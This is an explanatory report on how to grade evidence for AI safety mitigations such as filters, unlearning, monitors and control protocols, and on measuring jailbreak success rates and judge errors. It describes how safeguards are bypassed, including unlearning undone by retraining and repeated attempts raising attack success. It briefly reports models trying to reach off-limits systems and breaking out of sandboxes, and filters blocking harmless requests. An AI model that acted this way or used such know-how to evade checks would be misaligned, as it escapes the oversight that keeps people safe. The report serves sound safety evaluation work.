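# Grading the Strength of Evidence Behind Deployed AI Safety Mitigations

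## What safety mitigations are and what it means to grade their evidence

A mitigation is any measure meant to lower the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. For example, companies that build powerful AI models train them to refuse dangerous requests, remove dangerous knowledge from them, screen users' inputs and the models' outputs, and monitor what the models do when they act on their own. A safeguard is a mitigation against misuse, meaning harm that a user deliberately seeks.

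When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model as "made safe for general use". It published a good deal of evidence, drawn from hours of attacks by outsiders, tests the company ran itself, and early usage figures. Other developers publish different kinds of evidence, or very little. Grading the evidence means taking a stated claim about a mitigation and rating how much confidence the tests behind it justify, using one scale for all developers.

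### Why release decisions now depend on safeguards

A developer can argue that a model is safe to release by showing either that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that the protections around it hold even if it has them. Until mid-2025, the large developers made the first argument. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, recorded the shift to the second. Within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might be able to give extremists, though not states, substantial help with a biological weapon.

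Three of the four (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) acted out of precaution, according to the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review that governments set up in 2023 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). They had tested their models before release and could not rule out that kind of misuse. This did not show that the danger was real, but the companies could no longer claim that it was absent, so their case for safety depended on the safeguards.

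The Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers, describes the industry's standard procedure for using mitigations in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). A company first tests whether a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. If it does, the company applies mitigations, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The stakes of the second step have since grown. Under the older kind of argument, a filter that missed some harmful requests mattered less, because the model could supposedly do little serious harm even without it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time the company has done so. With the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it, judging that its safeguards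 "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are the same underlying model, and that Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everybody.

### Five types of mitigation

The word "mitigation" covers many kinds of measures. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks, and about 30% concerned governance and oversight, such as board structures and whistleblower protections. They also found that people use the same term for different things. "Red teaming", roughly the practice of attacking a system to find its weak points, can mean many methods, and there is little agreement on who should do it. When developers say that a model is protected, they are mostly relying on five types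 of technical mitigation.

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests by itself. The developer trains the model on such requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining. The model still has the knowledge afterwards. Refusal training fails when the model gives help it should have withheld, often in response to a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block.

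Unlearning and data filtering target the model's dangerous knowledge instead. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data before training, while unlearning changes a model that has already learned from it. These mitigations fail if the model can still do the dangerous task, whether or not it refuses, perhaps because it pieced the knowledge together from harmless sources or because somebody put the knowledge back. The Frontier Model Forum describes both problems and notes that removing knowledge also has a drawback, since the same pathogen data that could help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines.

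A filter is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs and can block them as they occur. When Fable 5's filters detect a request in a sensitive area, a less capable model answers instead. A filter can miss a harmful exchange or block a harmless one. At launch, Anthropic admitted that it had tuned Fable 5's filters to be cautious and that they would catch some harmless requests. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

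Monitors review a model's actions or reasoning and flag problems, either as they happen or afterwards. In August 2026, OpenAI described how its monitors read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, and trigger a security response to interrupt high-risk activity. Monitoring can fail because the monitor misses a problem or because nobody acts on the flag in time.

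A control protocol is a set of rules that combines monitors, restrictions and human review, and its designers assume that the model might have bad aims. For example, the rules might let a model work freely inside a closed environment but require a person to approve any action that affects something outside it. The protocol fails when a harmful act gets past all the rules, so the record of any single component is a poor guide to how well the whole protocol works.

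Developers usually stack several mitigations, which is sensible but makes the evidence harder to interpret. When a stacked system withstands an attack, evaluators cannot tell from that result alone which layer stopped it, or whether the others would have stopped it without that layer. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing layers separately and in combination for roughly this reason.

### Size, certainty and adequacy

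People who ask whether a mitigation "works" may want to know how much it reduces failures, how certain that estimate is, or whether the reduction is enough for the risk involved. Much confusion comes from answering one of these questions and assuming that settles the others.

The size of a mitigation's effect can mean its efficacy, which is how much it reduces failures under test conditions, or its effectiveness, which is how much it reduces harm in deployment. OpenAI reports an efficacy result for Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of real attacks this difference prevents can't be determined from refusal rates alone, because it depends on who the attackers are, what else they can use and how they respond to a refusal.

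Certainty is a separate matter, because one can be very sure of a small effect. Unlearning in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is a good example. Bengio and colleagues cite half a dozen works for the finding that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have every reason to want the technique to succeed, also warns that modest effort may undo it. Against someone who can retrain the model, then, this is a weak safeguard on fairly convincing evidence. (Against someone who can only send messages to a model on a company's servers, the same finding means much less.)

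xAI offers the opposite case. In 2025 the company reported that its models, even without filters, answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% under a jailbreak. Few safeguards look better on paper. But *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* points out that nobody had published an outside assessment, that xAI had not explained what its additional "filters" were, and that the model did not refuse direct requests about a chemical weapon. The post allows that this last gap might be deliberate, with safeguards that are narrow but effective. Perhaps so. A reader has no way to tell, and a 1% failure rate means little until one knows which requests the testers sent and how hard they tried. The same post found the evidence from OpenAI, and especially from Anthropic, decent though short of a full case for safety. All these companies were making much the same claim.

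Whether a mitigation is adequate depends on the risk as well as on the mitigation, so better testing of the mitigation cannot settle the question alone. Suppose everyone agreed that a filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful attempts. That rate may be adequate if the attempts are to write scam emails, but not if they are serious attempts to build a weapon that could kill thousands, since even one success may be unacceptable.

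This kind of disagreement arose over Fable 5 within days of its launch. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to the model and to Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "abruptly disabled" after US gov. ban* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says officials believed that adversaries could use a jailbreak to make the models find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied, in a statement that the blogger Willison (2026) quoted, that it had seen only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and that other companies' models offered the same level of capability. On the public record, the two sides seem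 to have disagreed less about whether something had got past the safeguards than about how much it mattered. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

No agreed rule exists for such cases. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) leaves each firm to work out which safeguards are sufficient, and Bengio and colleagues note that companies' safety frameworks lack clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk. An evidence grade rates certainty, so it does not supply the missing rule, but whoever decides whether safeguards are adequate can use it as one input.

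### What a claim has to specify

The phrase "made safe for general use" is too vague to grade until someone specifies the harm, the attacker, the system configuration and the date. Anthropic provides much of this information later in its announcement, which makes Fable 5 a convenient example.

Its new filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to extract the model's abilities in order to train a competing one). The test results Anthropic gives for the filters are about cyberattacks. A good result there gives only limited support to a claim about biology, where a filter has to recognise quite different material.

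The attackers in those tests also varied a lot. One outside partner sent single harmful requests, some of them using any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Participants in a bug bounty, which invites outsiders to look for weaknesses, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one within a brief initial period. These results do not contradict each other, because a claim that holds against someone who copies a public technique and gives up after one message may not hold against a government team with expertise and time. OpenAI adds a case with no malicious user, where the attacker is in effect the model itself, taking harmful actions that nobody authorised.

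A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model under two names, and Anthropic planned a further version for selected biologists with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. In one of its cyber evaluations, Anthropic tested Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests, whereas ordinary users would have received an answer from a weaker model. The testers did not try to evade the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that neither figure describes normal use.

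Dates matter because the systems keep changing. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique behind the export controls in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five weeks later Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as the previous model's. Both may well be true, since a filter can stop catching innocent requests without letting through more harmful ones. But Anthropic's claim of equal strength is about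 a changed system, and the thousand hours of testing in June are not evidence for it. A new model can also weaken a mitigation that nobody has changed. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

A fully specified claim about Fable 5 might be that, in June 2026, outsiders in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours testing the launch version's filters and found no universal jailbreak for getting help with cyberattacks. This claim is much narrower than the one in the announcement's first sentence, and other people could check it.

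### The verdict of the International AI Safety Report

The same international review gives the broadest assessment of how well safeguards perform. Its Second Key Update (Bengio et al., November 2025) concludes that the overall effectiveness of current measures "remains uncertain", and that experts disagree about whether the measures are appropriate or sufficient. It attributes the uncertainty to a shortage of shared metrics and evaluation methods for judging how safeguards perform in the real world over time. The update also reports progress against prompt injection, the use of specially built inputs to get around safeguards. Developers' own figures show that its success rate is slowly falling, though attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

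The full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. It finds that safeguards are not all "equally proven in the real world" and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about them. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. Its table of safeguards calls content filters "very effective" at reducing accidental harm and misuse, then notes that some attacks defeat them. Most other entries also give a benefit followed by a limitation, but they don't rate how confident readers should be in either. The closest thing to a rating is an asterisk in the Second Key Update's reference list, which marks works that AI companies published or that mostly company-affiliated authors wrote.

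Both documents predate Fable 5 and Astra, and developers have published many more test results since. Common measures have developed more slowly. In September 2026, OpenAI was still working with industry partners to define a shared rating system for jailbreaks.

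## A four-step scale for grading the evidence

Medicine faced this problem long before AI did. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013) write in the *GRADE Handbook* that health organisations used to grade evidence on many competing scales, which often failed to separate the quality of the evidence for a treatment from how strongly to recommend it. In 2000 a working group began developing a common system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted.

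Much of GRADE applies to AI mitigations, but not its starting rule, which depends on the assumption that nobody is trying to defeat the treatment.

### How GRADE works

GRADE rates the evidence about one outcome at a time as high, moderate, low or very low. *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, a medical review of jaw disorders, gives the usual definitions. High means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to their estimate. Moderate means it is probably close but could differ substantially, low means it may differ substantially, and very low means it probably does. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* explains that each level also has a matching phrase. A treatment "reduces" a risk when the evidence is high, "probably reduces" it when moderate, "may reduce" it when low, and has "very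 uncertain" effects when very low.

The starting level depends on study design. In *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), randomised trials start at high and other studies normally start at low. Random assignment makes it likely that treated and untreated patients differ only in the treatment. Without it, the treated patients may have been healthier to begin with.

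Reviewers then look for five reasons to lower the rating:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran a study, such as assessors who knew which patients had received the treatment
- inconsistency, when studies disagree and nobody can explain why
- indirectness, when the patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question
- imprecision, when there were so few participants or events that the true effect could lie within a wide range
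- publication bias, when researchers have probably left unfavourable studies unpublished

Each reason costs one level, or two if the problem is very serious.

Schünemann and colleagues illustrate this with compression stockings on long flights. Nine trials showed that stockings cut symptomless blood clots from about 10 per 1,000 low-risk passengers to 1, and the evidence for that is graded high. The evidence on clots in surface veins is graded moderate because the range of plausible results includes no benefit. The evidence on swollen legs is graded low because the researchers had not validated their measure of swelling and the assessors knew who had worn stockings. The stockings have a separate grade for each outcome instead of an overall grade, and an AI filter should be graded the same way.

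Reviewers can also raise a rating, mostly for studies without randomisation. The rating can go up one level if a treatment more than halves a risk, and two levels if it cuts the risk by more than four fifths. A dose-response pattern, in which more treatment brings a larger effect, can also raise it. Reviewers can also raise the rating when all the likely biases would have hidden the effect, because the true effect is then probably larger than it looks. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a simplified version of the system, keeps only large effects and dose-response as reasons for raising a rating. Under this version, reviewers consider the direction of bias when deciding whether to lower a rating.

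Grading still requires judgement. The *GRADE Handbook* cites evidence that trained raters reach reliable assessments, but acknowledges that they will sometimes legitimately disagree. The advantage is that a critic can see which step to dispute. The handbook also separates certainty in the evidence from the strength of a recommendation. For one type of lung cancer, high-quality trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months, yet a panel may recommend it only weakly because of the side effects. Similarly, a developer could sensibly use a filter supported by poor evidence if it were cheap to run and rarely inconvenienced users.

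### What changes when there is an attacker

Unlike doctors comparing treatments, AI evaluators can send exactly the same requests to the same model with and without a filter, so they don't have to worry much about hidden differences between the two groups. Under GRADE's starting rule, nearly every such comparison would start with a rating of high.

A low failure rate on a fixed list of attacks is mainly evidence about that list, because attackers study a defence, drop what fails and share what works. Medical results are more likely to keep applying. None of the 2,821 passengers in the stockings trials had a clot in the lungs, and Schünemann and colleagues allow that such a result may deserve a high rating if the researchers checked properly. Next year's passengers will have much the same blood, whereas attackers will have changed their methods. Claude Fable 5 survived its bug bounty, yet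 the UK AI Security Institute soon made progress towards a universal jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) avoids naming an ideal combination of safeguards for roughly this reason, since measuring resilience to novel attacks is still an active area of research.

So for AI, adaptive tests should take the place that randomised trials have in medicine. Large effects should also not raise a grade, although they can in medicine. Guyatt and colleagues defend the medical rule with modelling that shows hidden differences between patients are very unlikely to explain a cut in risk of more than four fifths. But a filter could cut successful attacks from 80% to 1% on a list of old jailbreaks and still fail against a new one the following week.

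The argument about the direction of bias applies well here. If testers had unlimited attempts and a full description of the filter, which ordinary users lack, and still failed to get past it, the unrealistic conditions should make the result more convincing. The relation between attackers' effort and failures is a looser counterpart to dose-response. A developer that reports how failures rise with each extra hour or attempt gives readers some basis for guessing what a more patient attacker would achieve.

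Medicine's way of grading studies without a comparison group also works for AI safeguards. Guyatt and colleagues almost always rate these studies very low, because nobody knows what would have happened without the treatment. They make an exception for harms that almost never occur on their own. A study of more than 97,000 outpatient colonoscopies found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000 patients, and since bowels rarely perforate spontaneously, that study alone provides high-certainty evidence of the harm. Similarly, a jailbreak that an outsider demonstrates and others can check is strong evidence that a safeguard can fail. A thousand unsuccessful attempts would be much weaker evidence that the safeguard cannot be broken.

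GRADE has had some use in machine learning. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to send each input only to the parts of an AI system that it needs, adapts GRADE's five reasons for lowering a grade to benchmark results. In the review, claims that one approach performs better than another start at low, partly because researchers chose their own baselines, and all of them ended at low or very low. These grades may be accurate, but they are too similar to be much help to anyone choosing between approaches.

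### Published schemes for AI

While it was still called the AI Safety Institute, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a five-step procedure for developers. In AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the steps run as follows:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve. A usage rule against cyberattacks, for example, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. It helps to name the attackers and any assumptions.
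2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, others keep such people out altogether, and others maintain the protection over time.
3. It gathers evidence, such as attacks by red teams on the whole system or its parts, tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. Third parties should either gather evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
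4. It plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes a justification. AISI sees value in showing this to relevant third parties and in posting a version publicly, with redactions if necessary.

The procedure is sensible, but it doesn't include a grade. A developer with one test on an old dataset and a developer with three outside red teams could both complete all five steps. The decision in step 5 also belongs to the developer, though outsiders may criticise it. (AISI and several collaborators have also written an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.)

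The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, focuses more on comparing companies. Its *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) makes seven recommendations. Two are that developers should report results on shared benchmarks, including how often safeguards block harmless prompts, and should report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents such a benchmark, which scores models on both refusing hazardous biology requests and answering safe ones.

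GovAI's third recommendation is to report on each major deployment configuration, because the same model may come with different safeguards for different customers. Two more are that developers explain how their requirements tighten as a model becomes more useful to attackers, and how they reassess safeguards after new findings. In the last two, GovAI says vetted researchers doing legitimate science should get special access, with extra oversight if the model's own restrictions are relaxed for them.

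GovAI also sketches how evaluators could combine results on the model, access controls and monitoring after release into composite "safeguard levels". These would help people judge whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against different attackers. But a composite level could make it hard to see whether a safeguard is weak or untested, so anyone who builds such levels would still need to grade the evidence behind them.

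Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, do combine the two. They assess released versions of AI agents (systems that act through software tools) on 40 features, such as whether a run can continue without limit. Each feature gets a rating *r* from 0 to 3 for how well the agent achieves it, and an evidence credit *e* for how well anyone has shown this. Documentation earns 0.5, code usually 0.7, the developer's own checked runs 0.85, a published test that anyone can rerun 0.95, and testing by the assessor or an independent party 1. By default they multiply the two:

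credit = (*r* / 3) × *e*

They also tested using the evidence as a cap on the rating:

credit = min(*r* / 3, *e*)

The choice between multiplication and the cap can change how individual features rank. For example, a strong safeguard (*r* = 3) might appear only in the documentation, while assessors find an adequate one (*r* = 2) in the code. With multiplication, the first scores 0.50 and the second 0.47, so the safeguard found only in the documentation ranks higher. With the cap, it still scores 0.50 but the one in the code scores 0.67, which seems the right order.

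Across 30 public agents, the cap raised the average score by 14.31 points out of 100 but changed only one agent's level, because minimum requirements mostly determine the levels. For example, an agent without evidence from actual runs can earn at most two of the seven stripes, and the seventh stripe requires independent testing of every safety behaviour. Setting minimum requirements seems better than any averaging formula, since a well-documented licence can't make up for an untested safeguard.

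The method's reliability is less reassuring. Naik and colleagues used language models as judges. When a new panel judged the same evidence, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. When the files shown to the judges changed as well, only 11 of 22 stayed the same, which was no better than chance. Graders of safety evidence who see only what a developer chose to publish have a similar problem, since their grades may depend on that selection. Naik and colleagues also set all the thresholds by their own judgement and have not calibrated any of them.

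### Why expert opinion ranks low

Another way to rate mitigations is to ask experts. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 specialists, out of 303 invited, on 27 measures. They said how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, bias, and chemical, biological and similar threats. Depending on the risk, 51% to 84% agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would reduce it. Agreement was highest, at 70% to 91%, for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information.

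Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to imagine that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. People could easily quote the resulting numbers as grades for deployed measures, which they are not. An expert's agreement that filters work under those conditions tells us very little about the filters companies actually run, and much of what we want to know is how well companies carry out their safeguards. The sample may also lean towards people who worry about AI. Industry made up 17.2% of those invited but 7.9% of those who replied.

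More basically, a survey doesn't test mitigations against attacks. If 84% of experts agree about filters, we learn that the belief is common among them, but they may all hold it for the same untested reason. Uuk and colleagues themselves call for empirical evidence on effectiveness. The survey is a reasonable guide to which measures to test first.

### The scale

The scale used from here on adapts these published criteria, mainly GRADE's, to AI mitigations. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has measured how often two people applying it would agree.

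An adaptive test of the deployed system starts at high if the testers also measured how often attacks succeed without the mitigation (a baseline). A test that lacks one or more of these features starts at low. Expert opinion, or a developer's assurance with no test described, gets a grade of very low. Each of five problems then lowers the grade by one level, or by two if it is severe.

| Reason to lower the grade | When it applies | Nearest GRADE reason |
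|---|---|---|
| Weak attackers | The testers had less skill, time or access than the attackers in the claim | Indirectness |
| No independent test | Only the organisation that built the mitigation has tested it | Risk of bias |
| Setting unlike deployment | Real users have different tools, settings or surrounding safeguards | Indirectness |
| Too few trials or unreliable scoring | A handful of extra failures would change the result, or scorers disagree about what counts as one | Imprecision, risk of bias |
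| Selective reporting | The developer left out relevant results, or readers have good reason to suspect so | Publication bias |

If a problem has already kept a test from starting at high, it does not lower the grade again. An unrealistic setting does not lower the grade if it made the attackers' job easier. No factor raises a grade. A claim that a safeguard *can* fail is a special case because one confirmed failure is enough for a high grade.

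Inconsistency has no row of its own because different attackers will naturally get different results. Under GRADE, reviewers report groups of patients separately when their results differ, and graders can do the same for novice attackers and government teams. If nobody can explain a disagreement between results, someone's scoring is probably unreliable.

Independent testers can still be weak attackers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities often get limited model access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. If an outside team has two days and an ordinary user account, the grade should not be lowered for lack of independence, but it may well still need lowering because the attackers were weak.

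The deployment row covers time as well as equipment. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for systems that predict how their surroundings will change, separates evidence about predictions, plans, executed behaviour and sustained operation, and warns that none of these automatically implies another. A week of good laboratory results for a filter is not evidence about sustained operation.

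Selective reporting deserves its own row, as an example from medicine shows. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Researchers could discover this only because the regulator had a list of all the trials. Readers of an AI company's launch announcement usually have no such list. Reporting standards would help, and McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose one called STREAM, which covers what developers disclose about tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology.

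### An invented example

Suppose a company releases a chatbot with a filter meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. The company claims that the filter cuts the share of harmful requests that get a useful answer from 80% to 2%, even when skilled biologists spend a month trying to get past it.

The company's own security staff ran the test. They knew how the filter worked, changed their approach whenever it blocked them, and attacked both the released chatbot and a copy without the filter. The evidence therefore starts with a grade of high.

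The staff were good at attacking chatbots, but none was a biologist and each spent only a week on it. The claim is about a stronger attacker, so the grade falls to moderate. It falls again, to low, because nobody outside the company has tested the filter. The testers were exempt from the account bans that ordinary users face after repeated blocks, but this helped the attackers, so it doesn't lower the grade. Of their 1,500 attempts against the filter, 30 succeeded, and two specialists who scored a sample separately agreed on nearly all of it. The company had announced its test plan in advance and reported every result. The grade stays low, and the appropriate wording is that the filter *may* cut the rate to 2% against these stronger attackers.

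If the claim were more modest and covered only generalists who have a week, the attackers in the test would match those in the claim, and the grade would be moderate. A claim that the filter stops *some* attempts would be even easier to support than one about exactly 2%. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers this choice of what to rate at length.

Suppose an outside team of biologists spends a month testing the filter. If they get the same 2%, the original claim's grade rises to high. If they get useful answers half the time, the claim is wrong, whatever its grade.

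### Objections to grading

Each grade applies to a claim that a safeguard can stop a particular kind of attacker, so one filter can have several grades. A single grade for the whole filter would hide the difference between stopping a bored teenager and stopping an intelligence service. Separate grades make the list longer, and people will still want one grade as a summary. The fairest choice is probably the grade for the most capable attacker that the developer says its safeguard can stop.

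Grades also go out of date quickly in AI. Naik and colleagues treat a result as expired after each new release and require a fresh assessment before anyone reuses one more than twelve months old. Even twelve months looks too long for a safeguard, given how soon Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters. Every grade therefore needs a date and a version, and when the developer changes the system, the grade drops until somebody repeats the test. Developers that update often will find it hard to keep a high grade, which is a real drawback, but otherwise they would get credit for tests of a product that nobody uses any more.

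An obvious way for a developer to game this scale is to choose a claim so narrow that a high grade is easy, for example that its filter stops novices who give up after ten minutes. The best defence is to fix the claim before looking at the evidence, based on the threats the developer has said it must guard against, as AISI's first step is meant to do. Other kinds of gaming are harder to prevent. Naik and colleagues worry that developers could document mechanisms that don't exist or add an approval step that approves everything by default, and they rely on evidence from actual runs to catch this. Medicine hasn't solved the problem either. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a 2025 reader's letter to the *BMJ*, objects that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. This is only one reader's opinion, but the risk is plausible and is a good reason to publish the reasons for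 each grade along with the grade.

A full account of a successful jailbreak would help attackers, but a developer can publish most of the reasons for a grade without one. The grade mostly depends on who the testers were, what access they had, how long they spent and what share of attempts succeeded. The developer can give the full details to a trusted outside party and publish a redacted version, as AISI suggests. A public grade could still draw attention to a poorly tested safeguard. But a low grade doesn't show whether the safeguard is weak, and attackers can often find that out by trying it. Customers and governments usually can't, or not as easily, so they lose more from secrecy than attackers do.

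## Measuring how often a safeguard fails

Most published evidence about safeguards consists of attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts in which a safeguard fails under stated rules. The rules can affect the rate as much as the safeguard does. Testers choose which harmful requests to use, how many attempts to allow, what counts as a success, who or what judges the answers, and what to compare the result with. Two teams that choose differently can test the same model and report very different rates without either making a mistake.

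*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing failure rates: they must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must measure it accurately. The paper draws an analogy with drug trials, where comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would not show that the new treatment is better. Published comparisons of jailbreaks often make this kind of mistake.

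### Requests, attempts and units

Sets of requests differ widely in size. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, while *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses 50. A larger set is no better if many of its requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests that an earlier team had written to break AI companies' usage policies, and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that reasonably answers such requests gets a high failure rate.

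Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index limited to harms that nearly everyone condemns. Its score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar harmless ones it answers, so that a model can't rank first by refusing everything. Combining the two is sensible, but readers can't work out a failure rate from the result. Artificial Analysis also tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models locally without safety classifiers, so a classifier may affect a closed model's score but not an open model's.

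More attempts give an attacker more chances. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

When *p* is 1%, this chance is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90 attempts against the same safeguard. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% with 392 attempts at each request and another scored 31% with one attempt. Even a method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison can't show which method is better. They also sent one model the 160 requests unaltered, 50 times each, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of them. The best of 17 specialised methods in the earlier team's study had scored 88% on that model, under a different judge.

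The formula needs a separate *p* for each request, and an average can hide the differences between requests. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1% of single attempts. If every request has a 1% chance of getting through, about 60% of them will get through at least once in 90 attempts each. If one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do, the share is still only 1% after 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied a model's settings. The single-attempt rate mostly stayed near 20%, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one. Readers could see the difference if testers reported the rate at several numbers of attempts.

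A single set of results can give several failure rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a public contest in which attackers broke models' safeguards in 2.8% of attempts (157,308 of 5.7 million), but about 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) managed at least one break. For the newest models, Gray Swan reports the chance of a break in one attempt. For requests about biological weapons, that chance is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Readers can compare those two figures with each other, but not with a count of universal jailbreaks.

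None of these rates measures how severe each failure was. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed rating each jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how broadly the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. Security teams already rate software flaws in a similar way.

### Judges and their errors

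Experts can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers mostly use automated judges. The simplest kind searches an answer for refusal phrases and counts a safeguard failure if it finds none. Others are language models instructed on what to look for.

Nguyen and colleagues applied three judges to eight attack methods on three small open models. One method succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. It ranked first under two of the judges and last under the other. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only restated the request, which avoids every refusal phrase without helping anyone. For a different method, the classifier was stricter than the language model, with a success rate of 0% compared with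 37.3%. They could not calculate how often each judge was wrong because they lacked reliable human labels for each answer.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels on two sets of answers, one of 400 and one of 330. The best judge agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. Another agreed on 85.5% of the second set, but Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 answers as successful jailbreaks, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 real ones. It would have given a success rate of 26% when the true rate was 22%. These rates are close because the two kinds of error partly cancel, and they may not cancel for another model.

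Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. If α is the true success rate, then on average

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × α) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − α))

False alarms distort the measured failure rate most when a safeguard rarely fails. Suppose a filter's true failure rate is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of successful attacks but wrongly flags 5.8% of the other answers, as the best judge did on Mu's first set. The measured rate is then about 7.5%, and roughly three quarters of the counted failures are false alarms. When most attacks succeed, missed successes matter more, and the measured rate tends to be too low.

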